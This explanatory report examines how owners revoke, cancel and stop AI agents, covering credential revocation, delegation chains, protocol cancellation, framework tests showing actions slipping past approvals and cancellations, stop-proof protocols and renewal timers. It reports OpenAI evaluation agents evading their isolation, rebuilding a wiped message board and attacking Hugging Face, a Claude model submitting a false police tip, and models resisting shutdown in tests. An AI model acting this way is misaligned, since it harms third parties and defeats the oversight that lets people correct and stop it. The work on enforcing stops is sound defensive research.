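An owner can't take back a password that an agent has copied. She can change it, which makes the copy useless for new sign-ins, but she then has to give the new password to every other person and system that uses it. Sessions that the agent opened with the old password may also continue, depending on the service. It's safer not to give the agent the password. *AI Identity* (2026) describes systems in which a vault holds the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. The owner can then cut off the agent by cancelling the reference, without changing the password.

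Keys the owner has lost track of are harder to cancel, because she first has to know they exist. An issuer's list of approved applications helps, but it covers only that issuer's keys. The shopkeeper might withdraw her agent's marketplace login and forget the key she gave it six months ago for a shipping service. If that key never expires, the agent can keep using it.

Revoking access doesn't remove information either. An agent that has read the shopkeeper's customer list may still have it after losing access to the database.

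A blockchain wallet is the most extreme case. Whoever holds its private key can sign payments, and the network accepts any valid payment that carries the right signature. With an ordinary wallet there is no issuer that can cancel the key. If the owner has her own copy, she can move the money to a new wallet, but the agent might move it first, and anything that people later send to the old address is still exposed. If only the agent has the key, she can't do even that. (Some wallets are themselves programs on a blockchain and can let the owner replace a key.)

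A spending approval is much safer than sharing the owner's key. Many tokens on Ethereum let an owner approve another address to spend up to a set amount of them, and the agent signs with its own key. To revoke the approval, the owner sends a transaction that sets the amount to zero. The agent can keep spending under the approval until the network processes that transaction, and she has to revoke each approval separately. An owner who wants an agent to handle cryptocurrency should therefore give it an approval with a low limit, or a separate wallet holding only what she can afford to lose.

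### Credentials passed down a chain

The shopkeeper's two helper agents may hold tokens of their own. They can get these through token exchange, in which software presents one token to an issuer and receives another for a different service or a narrower task. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes this as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the two tokens. An issuer may cancel the new token when the owner revokes the old one, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. Both helpers could therefore still have access after the shopkeeper revokes her agent's token.

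Some designs let an agent make a restricted version of its token for another agent without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in chains of such tokens "largely unsolved", because there is no clear way to pass a revocation down the whole chain. It suggests limiting the number of operations to reduce the damage when revocation comes late.

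Even if the news reached every helper instantly, it wouldn't be obvious which of them should stop. Suppose one of the shopkeeper's helpers books couriers, and the owner of a nearby café uses the same helper through an ordering agent:

- shopkeeper → buying agent → courier helper
- café owner → ordering agent → courier helper

When the shopkeeper withdraws her buying agent's authority, a simple rule, called a cascade, is to also withdraw all authority passed down from that agent. This would stop the courier helper, and with it the café's deliveries, although the café owner never withdrew anything.

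Leaving the helper running because the café still needs it can cause the opposite problem. The helper might have a list of the shopkeeper's parcels to send and permission to charge her account. Unless someone separates the two owners' work, it could keep booking couriers at her expense. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a shared worker can in this way "launder" authority that an owner has withdrawn.

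### Revoking a single link

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that owners and agents revoke individual links in the chain. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid links connects it to a trusted starting point, such as an owner. If G is the whole network and e is the withdrawn link, the agents that should stop are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

meaning those that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. The proposal has five requirements:

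1. A revocation names the link that someone is withdrawing, and not a whole agent or everything below it.
2. An agent with another valid path keeps working.
3. An agent that has lost every path stops, even if another company runs it.
4. A service can check the result from signed records it already holds, without asking a central authority.
5. Software works out the effect of simultaneous revocations together.

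In the courier example, the rules give these results.

| Withdrawn link | Agents a cascade stops | Agents VERA stops |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper → buying agent | Buying agent and courier helper | Buying agent |
| Buying agent → courier helper | Courier helper | None |
| Both links to the courier helper | Courier helper | Courier helper |

The last row shows why the fifth requirement matters. Software that checked each withdrawal separately would never stop the helper, because each time the helper would still have the other link. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random networks. In about 21% of cases, it left at least one agent running that should have stopped.

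To meet the fourth requirement, whoever grants a link signs it, and the operator of the receiving agent signs a list of all the links that agent has accepted. This prevents someone from hiding the café's link to make the courier helper look cut off. Only whoever granted a link can revoke it. In a network of 2,000 agents, working out which ones should stop took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took about half a second.

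In the main test, Liu and colleagues used LangGraph, a framework for building agents, to run 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. Thirteen of the combinations included an agent with more than one parent. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid link, VERA always kept the agent running, while a cascade always stopped it. That result follows almost directly from the two rules. The results over 1,960 withdrawals are more informative. A cascade stopped exactly the right agents, as defined by VERA's own rule, only 35.7% of the time. A cascade confined to one company's systems did so 49.0% of the time, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another company.

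These workflows were controlled tests, so the percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary use. But sharing seems common. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 outside applications, and 31 of them had a component with more than one parent.

VERA's rule works only if any one valid path is enough. If the shopkeeper and the café owner had agreed that the helper needed approval from both, it should stop as soon as either withdrew, which would require a different rule. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so the earlier delays still apply. With a 5-minute token and another minute for the revocation to arrive, an agent that makes two purchases a minute could make 12 more.

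Keeping the helper active also doesn't settle what happens to the shopkeeper's parcels. VERA's links can record whose account and which actions they cover, which would help show that the café's permission doesn't extend to charging the shopkeeper. Zhu and Wang go further and attach each piece of work to the authority behind it. When the shopkeeper withdraws her authority, unfinished work that relied on it has to end, unless the café's authority is sufficient by itself and the system formally transfers the work to it. Bookings that a courier company accepted before the revocation need separate treatment. If a service can't provide evidence that it has complied, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate. The prototype gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios, though none involved a real outside provider.

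Revoking single links also limits what one owner can do about a misbehaving helper. If the courier helper starts sending abusive messages to drivers, the shopkeeper can withdraw her own link, but the helper will keep running until the café owner withdraws the other link.

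## Cancelling orders and tasks already under way

Orders and tasks that outside services have already accepted need a cancellation of their own, which can arrive too late or have no effect.

### Cancel-all on an exchange

Financial exchanges have dealt with this problem for decades, because a trading program can place orders much faster than a person can withdraw them. An open order is an offer to buy or sell that waits on the exchange's computer until somebody accepts it, it expires or the trader cancels it. Many exchanges accept a mass-cancel message, their form of cancel-all. In FIX, a message standard widely used in the industry, the trader's program sends one request to cancel, for example, all its open orders or all those for one company's shares. The exchange accepts or rejects the request and reports separately on each order. It may report that it was too late to cancel some of them.

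An exchange handles messages in sequence, so a cancellation stops a trade only if the exchange reaches it before somebody else's matching offer. Otherwise the trade stands, even if the trader had already sent the cancellation. If an order has partly traded, the cancellation withdraws only the rest. Until the reports come back, the trader doesn't know which orders have traded.

Suppose the shopkeeper's marketplace had the same command and she used it at noon. Six of her agent's 40 bids have already won, and a seventh wins in the second before the marketplace processes her request. Cancel-all withdraws the other 33 and saves her 4,125 dollars, but she still owes 875 dollars for the seven that won.

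A completed trade also leaves the trader with a position, meaning the shares now owned or owed. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the program left Knight with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. Cancelling open orders can't remove such positions. To close them, the firm has to make new trades at whatever prices others will accept.

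Cancel-all can even add to the risk. If one of the open orders would have sold the shares automatically once their price fell, the trader still has the shares after cancelling but has lost the protection. Some exchanges also offer a kill switch, which blocks new orders from the program as well. (Many can also cancel orders automatically when they lose contact with the trader.)

### Cancellation in agent protocols

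On an exchange, one computer determines whether an order is still open. An agent's tasks may run on several companies' computers, and the usual protocols let each company's software determine how to respond to a cancellation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the agent's software cancels a request by sending a notice that identifies the request. The tool should then stop the work and send no reply, but it may ignore the notice, for instance if it has already finished or can't cancel that kind of work. The owner can't treat the lack of a reply as confirmation, because she would also get no reply if the notice got lost or the tool was still working.

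In the next version, Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent's software cancels a request to a web-based tool by closing the connection that would have carried the answer. It should do the same when a request exceeds its time limit. A message that a purchase "timed out" therefore means the software stopped waiting, and the purchase may still have gone through.

How a tool responds to a cancellation depends on its programmer. According to Model Context Protocol's guide for C# developers, a cancellation triggers a signal inside the tool, "allowing the handler to stop work gracefully". A tool that wasn't programmed to check for that signal would carry on. The 2025 version of the protocol also had a separate cancel command for long-running tasks, which gave the owner more information by returning the task's final state. A later Model Context Protocol proposal moved those tasks out of the core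 standard into an extension, so an owner can't assume that every tool supports them.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to one another, is similar. According to its documentation, a server will attempt to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Zhu and Wang note that cancellation can't be guaranteed when remote work may already have passed a point of no return. For example, a courier company's software can't cancel a delivery that has already happened. A2A also has no cancel-all command, so the owner has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually.

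Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, compared the stop controls of these two protocols and five agent frameworks.

| System | What the owner can stop | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The task continues because the attempt fails |
| MCP | A request or a task | The tool ignores the cancellation |
| LangGraph | One run or many | A tool call that has started takes effect |
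| AutoGen | A run or the whole system | Tools that can't be interrupted finish, as does the current message |
| CrewAI | Nothing directly, though it has time and step limits | Actions take place before human review |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A run, immediately or after the current turn | Tools that can't be interrupted finish |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents or the whole system | Agents that have received a message continue |

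These are controls for developers, and finished products may give the owner less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, found several with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A product may have an undocumented stop button, but an owner in a hurry might not find it.

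### When other agents have already used the result

None of the seven systems has a control that finds which other agents relied on a faulty result. To test how much this matters, Zhan and colleagues ran teams of seven agents, planted an error in one agent's output and then used the available controls. With A2A, cancelling the agent that made the error prevented all further wrong actions in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling every task prevented further wrong actions in all 42 runs, but also lost all the sound work that was at risk.

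Cancelling actions that were waiting to run would have helped very little. In the runs where the alert came late, 76 wrong actions could still be prevented, but the agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't run yet. If the shopkeeper's agent had misread a price list and passed it to its helpers, cancelling the agent's bids wouldn't stop the helpers from ordering packaging for the same goods.

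LangGraph can also return a run to an earlier checkpoint and carry on from there. This prevented further wrong actions in all 18 runs, but the agents had to repeat 111 tasks, including 25 actions on outside systems. Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's records but doesn't undo its actions on outside systems, so an agent that had already bought something could buy it again.

Airlock, a system built by Zhan and colleagues, records which agents read which outputs and blocks only the actions that a faulty output could have influenced. It prevented further wrong actions in all 42 runs, and preserved a median of 83% of the sound work under one setting and 100% under the other. The comparison favored Airlock in one respect, because the alert identified exactly where the error began. Airlock also depends on its records keeping up with the agents. In a stress test with 63 agents, the records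 fell behind by tens of seconds, and further wrong actions occurred in 21 of 22 runs.

Stopping every running agent may not prevent new ones from doing the same thing. Zhan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, who were supposed to be isolated from one another, used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

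### Actions that happen after a stop

A stop can also fail inside the agent's own software. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks to see whether an action could still happen while a run was waiting for approval, after someone had cancelled it, or after it had timed out.

The tests used no language model, which removed a source of randomness and meant that any failure came from the framework. Khan wrote small workflows out of ordinary functions. Each "action" added a line to a log, which recorded exactly when and how often the action happened. Khan set the criterion for each failure before running the test. A framework failed the cancellation test if it reported that the run was cancelled and the action happened afterwards. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

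| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Yes | Reported the timeout only after the action |

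When an agent does two things in parallel, the framework pauses only the branch that contains the approval request. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent asks her to approve a large purchase and, in the same step, emails the supplier to expect the order. By the time she refuses the purchase, the email has already gone. Answering faster wouldn't help, because in every failed test the action happened before the framework could accept an answer.

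Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to test which actions run despite the pause for approval. Actions on a parallel branch in the same step as the approval request always ran (577 of 577). Actions after the approval on the same path never did (0 of 363), and neither did parallel actions in later steps (0 of 331). A developer can therefore avoid the problem by putting the approval directly before the action it is meant to control. The pause is dangerous only if people assume it covers everything the agent is doing.

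Whether a cancelled action still happened depended on how the tool's code ran. Python tools that regularly return control to the framework stopped cleanly in all three frameworks where Khan tested them. Tools that ran on a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt, finished anyway in all five Python frameworks. In JavaScript, even tools that regularly return control finished. An owner who presses "cancel" has no obvious way to know which kind of tool is running.

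Khan found the same dependence in Temporal, a system that companies use to run long processes reliably. A task that regularly checked in with Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while an otherwise identical task that never checked in completed its action.

The timeout results show that developers can avoid some of these failures. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least prevents a false report that the tool has stopped. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, as a developer might. In both frameworks, the action then happened after the reported timeout.

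### How often this happens

Khan tested whether real models trigger the approval problem by running four of them in LangGraph on three tasks that had caused it in earlier tests. Each model attempted each task 100 times. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action that needed approval happened during the pause.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened early |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
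| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

These were the runs in which the model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one, such as looking up a record. Whenever a model did that, the consequential action went ahead. This could largely be predicted from the earlier tests, because Khan's workflow put the approval request and the action on separate branches. The live runs therefore mainly measure how often these models make such combined requests on tasks chosen to encourage them.

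In ordinary tasks, models much less often combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the same set of requests. Khan had GPT-4o and Claude handle customer-service cases from τ-bench, an existing test set about shops and airlines. The models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none of them also contained a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information before acting.

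GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 sets. This may be a worse problem, because an owner still considering one action might find that the other has already happened. In another test, the tasks called for two separate actions, such as releasing new software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. So the risk seems to depend heavily on the task, and newer models may behave differently.

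Reports from developers give some support to the laboratory results. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. But none described an action taking place while a person was still deciding whether to approve it. People might not notice such an action or might blame the tool, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

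### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to admit each action before a tool carries it out. It applies four rules:

- An action that needs approval waits until someone decides.
- A rejected action stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- The gate admits the same action only once.
- After a run is cancelled, the gate refuses all further actions from it.

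The framework may still proceed before the owner decides, but it can only submit a request, which the gate holds or refuses. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none happened during the pause. The gate also blocked actions that came after cancellation or a timeout in the frameworks that had failed those tests. In 20 ordinary shop cases, it allowed all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

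This works only if every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can act without permission. Khan reduced this risk by using the operating system to block the tools' other network connections, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Files and other local channels need further restrictions. Tools are supposed to do nothing when they can't reach the gate, so if it breaks down, the agent's useful work stops too.

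The gate can't recall an action it has let through. If the bank is already processing a payment request, the owner has to deal with the bank. For the same reason, the gate can't withdraw the shopkeeper's 40 open bids.

Khan's results also don't show how well closed commercial agents stop, because the tests needed software that Khan could run and inspect. The owner of a closed agent has to rely on the supplier's testing.

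### What proof of a complete stop would take

An owner might want to know that nothing is left running, but ordinary reports can't establish this, even when they are all true. Zhu and Wang give an example that fits the shopkeeper's courier helper. Suppose the helper has reserved a van and queued a message with the courier company to confirm the booking. The shopkeeper then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. But the message is already in the queue, so a program at the courier company can still read it and turn the reservation into a paid booking.

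Zhu and Wang's protocol would allow the shopkeeper to declare the stop complete only after these steps:

1. **The cut.** The system that issued the agent's authority records that the authority has ended. In the same operation it fixes a list of the services involved and the messages already sent under that authority. Nobody can now extend the old authority or pass it on, but work that already has permission can still go ahead.
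2. **A barrier at each service.** Each service blocks the old authority at the point where it decides whether to accept an action. It also provides a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before the barrier.
3. **Accounting for messages.** The services show what happened to every message that was in transit at the cut.
4. **A verdict.** A separate program checks the evidence.

For example, the shopkeeper might make the cut at 12:00, and the courier company might install its barrier at 12:01. A booking that the company accepts at 12:00:30 stands, and the company has to provide a receipt for it. The company refuses a booking that arrives at 12:02. The services' clocks don't need to agree, because each service only has to check whether an action came before or after its own barrier.

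The message accounting is necessary because two services can both truthfully report that they have no work left. The marketplace might report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the courier company might report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. The protocol therefore gives each message its own identifier and requires that

messages sent before the cut = messages accepted, refused or expired.

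The two sides have to match message by message. If the program compared only the totals, one lost message and one message counted twice would cancel out. A service that accepted a message also has to account for the work that followed.

The program then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Stopped:** every barrier is in place, and the services have accounted for all the work and messages.
- **Not stopped:** something is known to be still running or unaccounted for, even if other evidence is missing.
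- **Cannot tell:** there is no known leftover, but evidence is missing or contradictory.

Under this protocol, a verdict of "cannot tell" never changes to "stopped" just because time has passed. A system limited to yes or no might treat a long silence as success. Some services will always produce "cannot tell", because they offer no way to query an action, block it or make it expire. Such a service could look the same from outside whether or not it still had a booking to process.

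### Testing the proof

Zhu and Wang's most useful tests compare how different kinds of stop affect the same late action. In these tests, a separate program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| What the test did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | Accepted in both tests |
| Made the cut without a barrier | Accepted in the one test |
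| Made the cut and installed a barrier | Refused in both tests |

The barrier also worked after a restart, and it stopped a process that had loaded its information before the cut. The late action was ready to run in every case, so the comparison shows fairly clearly that the barrier caused the difference in results. A separately written program checked the records and rejected all 44 that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

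These small tests check whether the software follows its own rules, not whether a real marketplace or courier company could provide the necessary evidence. The protocol also assumes that the list of services is complete and that their barriers and records are trustworthy. If the shopkeeper's agent had an account that nobody put on the list, the protocol could return the verdict "stopped" while orders kept going out through that account.

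With today's agent protocols, an owner who asked for this proof would probably often get a "cannot tell" verdict. An MCP or A2A acknowledgement doesn't show that a service has installed a barrier. One uncooperative service prevents a "stopped" verdict, even if the owner's other services comply fully.

A "stopped" verdict would mean only that the services on the list will accept no further actions under the old authority. It wouldn't undo the booking made before the barrier, and the courier helper could still be working for the café.

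### What is left of the premise of reach

With current agent software, an owner's command to stop does not always prevent further effects. All six frameworks in Khan's tests allowed at least one kind of action after cancellation, and the main agent protocols don't guarantee that a cancelled task will end. Yue's messages to OpenClaw failed at an earlier stage, before any command to stop had taken effect. Some models have also resisted being shut down in tests, which is another reason to enforce a stop outside the model.

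How much this matters depends on what still goes through. Khan estimates that a failed cancellation or timeout usually lets through one action already in progress. For the shopkeeper, that might be one $125 purchase, which she could probably tolerate. For an agent that moves a company's savings or deletes its only copy of a database, one action could do most of the possible damage. More actions also go through when an agent has many open orders or has passed work to others.

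An owner can prevent actions that no service has accepted yet, provided that each service enforces the stop. Actions already accepted may still go through, but owners can reduce that risk by limiting how much an agent may have outstanding. If the shopkeeper had allowed only five open bids of 125 dollars at a time, at most 625 dollars of bids could have won before cancel-all took effect. If a single action could do unacceptable harm, she would need to approve it before the agent submits it rather than rely on cancelling it.

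## When the owner is absent or does not notice

The premise of notice is that the owner learns of the harm while stopping the agent can still prevent much of it. This premise can fail in four ways. The owner may not know about the harm. She may see that something is wrong but be unable to find the cause. She may understand the problem but act too slowly. Or there may be nobody to notice, because the owner has died, lost mental capacity, become insolvent or forgotten that the agent exists. Better monitoring helps an owner who doesn't know about the harm, but it helps less if she is too slow and doesn't help if she has died.

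### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, a faulty program lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars. Knight was about as well placed to notice as an owner can be, because it was losing its own money and its staff were at work. They could have disconnected the program from the market. The program was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it also sent orders without a person approving each one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

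The program split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old function, Power Peg, had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter without retesting the function, and left the old code on its servers. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, customer orders that reached the eighth server therefore started the old function, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

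In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight to make 4 million trades. It ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want and had sold 3.15 billion dollars of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss averaged about 10 million dollars a minute.

Knight had a warning before any of this happened. From 8:01 am, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything.

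Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

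They looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders that reached those servers then started Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

Disconnecting the program would have been safer than repairing it, and staff could have done it without knowing the cause of the problem. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Some hesitation would have been understandable, since the program handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and stopping it would have interrupted customers' orders, though the SEC's order doesn't say whether this was the reason. But Knight was losing 10 million dollars a minute, so even a one-in-ten chance that the program was at fault would have justified disconnecting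 it, unless the interruption cost more than a million dollars a minute.

An automatic limit would have acted much faster than any person. If the unwanted positions had built up in that account at an even pace, they would have passed 2 million dollars in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It later paid 12 million dollars to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

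The same problem arises on a small scale. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent starts buying worthless stock at 250 dollars a minute, and her bank alerts her after two minutes, when it has spent 500. She reads the alert ten minutes later and needs another three minutes to find the right page and cancel the payment token. By then the agent has spent 3,750 of its 5,000 dollars, even though she has done nothing wrong.

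### Agents whose owners did not know

Knight saw its own losses, but when an agent harms somebody else, its owner may have no comparable sign that anything is wrong. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example, although OpenAI had far better monitoring than most people will have. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

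| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and later resumes its evaluations |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has dealt with an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
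| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI did not work out that the agents were its own until nine days after they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. It used AI systems to sort its security alerts and others to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

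Some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident weren't aware of the message board or of how significant the communication between agents was. The people on call in June received an alert but judged that it didn't justify a stop. So for an organisation to notice what an agent is doing, the information has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the agent. A sole owner like the shopkeeper doesn't have this problem, but she has no security team to watch the agent for her.

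Agents can run at night and on weekends, when most owners are not working. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

A less harmful case went unnoticed for much longer. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description,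 although the page contained no description.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the website received it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They hadn't noticed the tip either, because the website's system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

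Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair because no detective read the tip. But the case shows a limit of stopping an agent as a safeguard, since the model had completed the harmful act once it submitted the form. An owner who found out a minute later could have apologised and withdrawn the tip, but could not have stopped the submission.

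Searching old records for such cases is useful but unreliable. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic's first review missed. The company disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened.

### How often people interrupt their agents

These cases all made the news, and they are weak evidence of how closely ordinary owners watch their agents. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a better guide. It covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and measures, among other things, how often users interrupt a turn, meaning a stretch of work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it.

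New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in roughly 9%, according to Blockchain News. New users also let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the increase may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

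The two trends are probably connected. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent act without approval, she has to interrupt it to stop a bad action. This mildly supports the premise that owners notice what their agents do, because it suggests that many people who stop approving every action are still watching.

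The study provides little information about owners who aren't watching, though, because it counts both unwatched turns and turns the user watched with satisfaction as turns without an interruption. An overall interruption rate of 9% could mean that users watch every turn and interrupt 9% of them, or that they watch only half and interrupt 18% of those.

An interruption rate also does not measure how many harmful actions people catch. Users interrupt for many reasons, such as remembering a detail they forgot to mention. To test the premise, researchers would need to know in how many turns an agent was doing harm and what share of those turns somebody stopped in time. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and they may have been more attentive from the start.

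Claude Code is also unusually easy to watch. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the study, and the user is often at the keyboard. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That is still much shorter than the 30 days the shopkeeper's agent can spend buying stock while she does something else.

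Asking the owner to approve more actions doesn't reliably ensure that she notices what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. An owner in that state may notice no more than an absent one, even though the system's records show her as present.

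### Timers that stop an agent by default

A dead man's timer handles the owner's absence by stopping the agent unless someone renews its permission before a deadline. Nobody has to notice a problem for the agent to stop.

Cryptocurrency exchanges offer a version of this for trading programs. On Kraken, one of the larger exchanges, it works as follows.

1. The trader's program sends a command called CancelAllOrdersAfter with a time limit, typically 60 seconds.
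2. The exchange starts a countdown.
3. The program repeats the command every 15 to 30 seconds, and each repeat restarts the countdown.
4. If the countdown reaches zero, the exchange cancels all the trader's open orders.

The timer runs on the exchange's computers, so it works even if the trader's machine has lost power. It has the usual limits of a cancel-all command. It also stays off after it has triggered, so a program that reconnects without setting it again would be trading without that protection.

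This kind of timer detects a lost connection or a crashed program, but not a missing owner. If the trader dies, a working program will keep renewing the timer every 15 seconds as long as the computer runs. The timer wouldn't have helped Knight either, because the faulty program was connected and working quickly the whole time.

The timer can detect that the owner is missing only if she alone can renew it. A link in an email isn't enough if the agent can read her email and click on it. A fingerprint or a physical security key is better. The timer should also run outside the agent's software, for example at the company that issues its tokens, so that a missed deadline ends the agent's access.

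Even a physical signal can wrongly indicate that an operator is in control. Many trains have a pedal that the driver must hold in position, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. In 2003 a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, in Australia, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the pedal in place. The train derailed at high speed and seven people died, including the driver. Many railways now also use devices that require the driver to respond at intervals. Similarly, an AI agent's permission to run is safer if the owner must actively renew it than if it continues until somebody cancels it.

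How often should the owner have to renew? Suppose she accidentally misses 2% of renewals. If she disappears at a random moment between two deadlines, the agent keeps running for half the renewal interval on average.

| Renewal interval | Average time an orphaned agent keeps running | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 7.3 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1.0 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.24 |

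If *T* is the interval in days and *p* is the chance of missing a renewal, the agent runs for *T*/2 days and there are 365*p*/*T* false stops a year. Multiplying the two gives 182.5*p*, or 3.65 when *p* is 2%, whatever the interval. Changing the interval can therefore only exchange one problem for the other. To improve both, the owner has to miss fewer renewals. (In practice, *p* might also change with the interval, because a daily habit is easier to keep than a monthly one.)

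Reminders are the obvious remedy for missed renewals, but allowing one miss may work even better. Suppose the agent stops only after two missed daily renewals in a row. If misses were independent, there would be a false stop about once every seven years, and an orphaned agent would run for 36 hours on average. Weekly renewal would cause more false stops and let an orphaned agent run longer. Real misses cluster, though, because an owner who is ill on Monday is often still ill on Tuesday. If half of all misses were followed by another the next day, there would be about two false stops a year.

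Whether two false stops a year are tolerable depends on the agent. The shopkeeper might lose an auction, which is a nuisance. A false stop would be more serious for an agent that reorders a clinic's medicines, so it would be better if a missed deadline only blocked that agent's unusual purchases and alerted a colleague.

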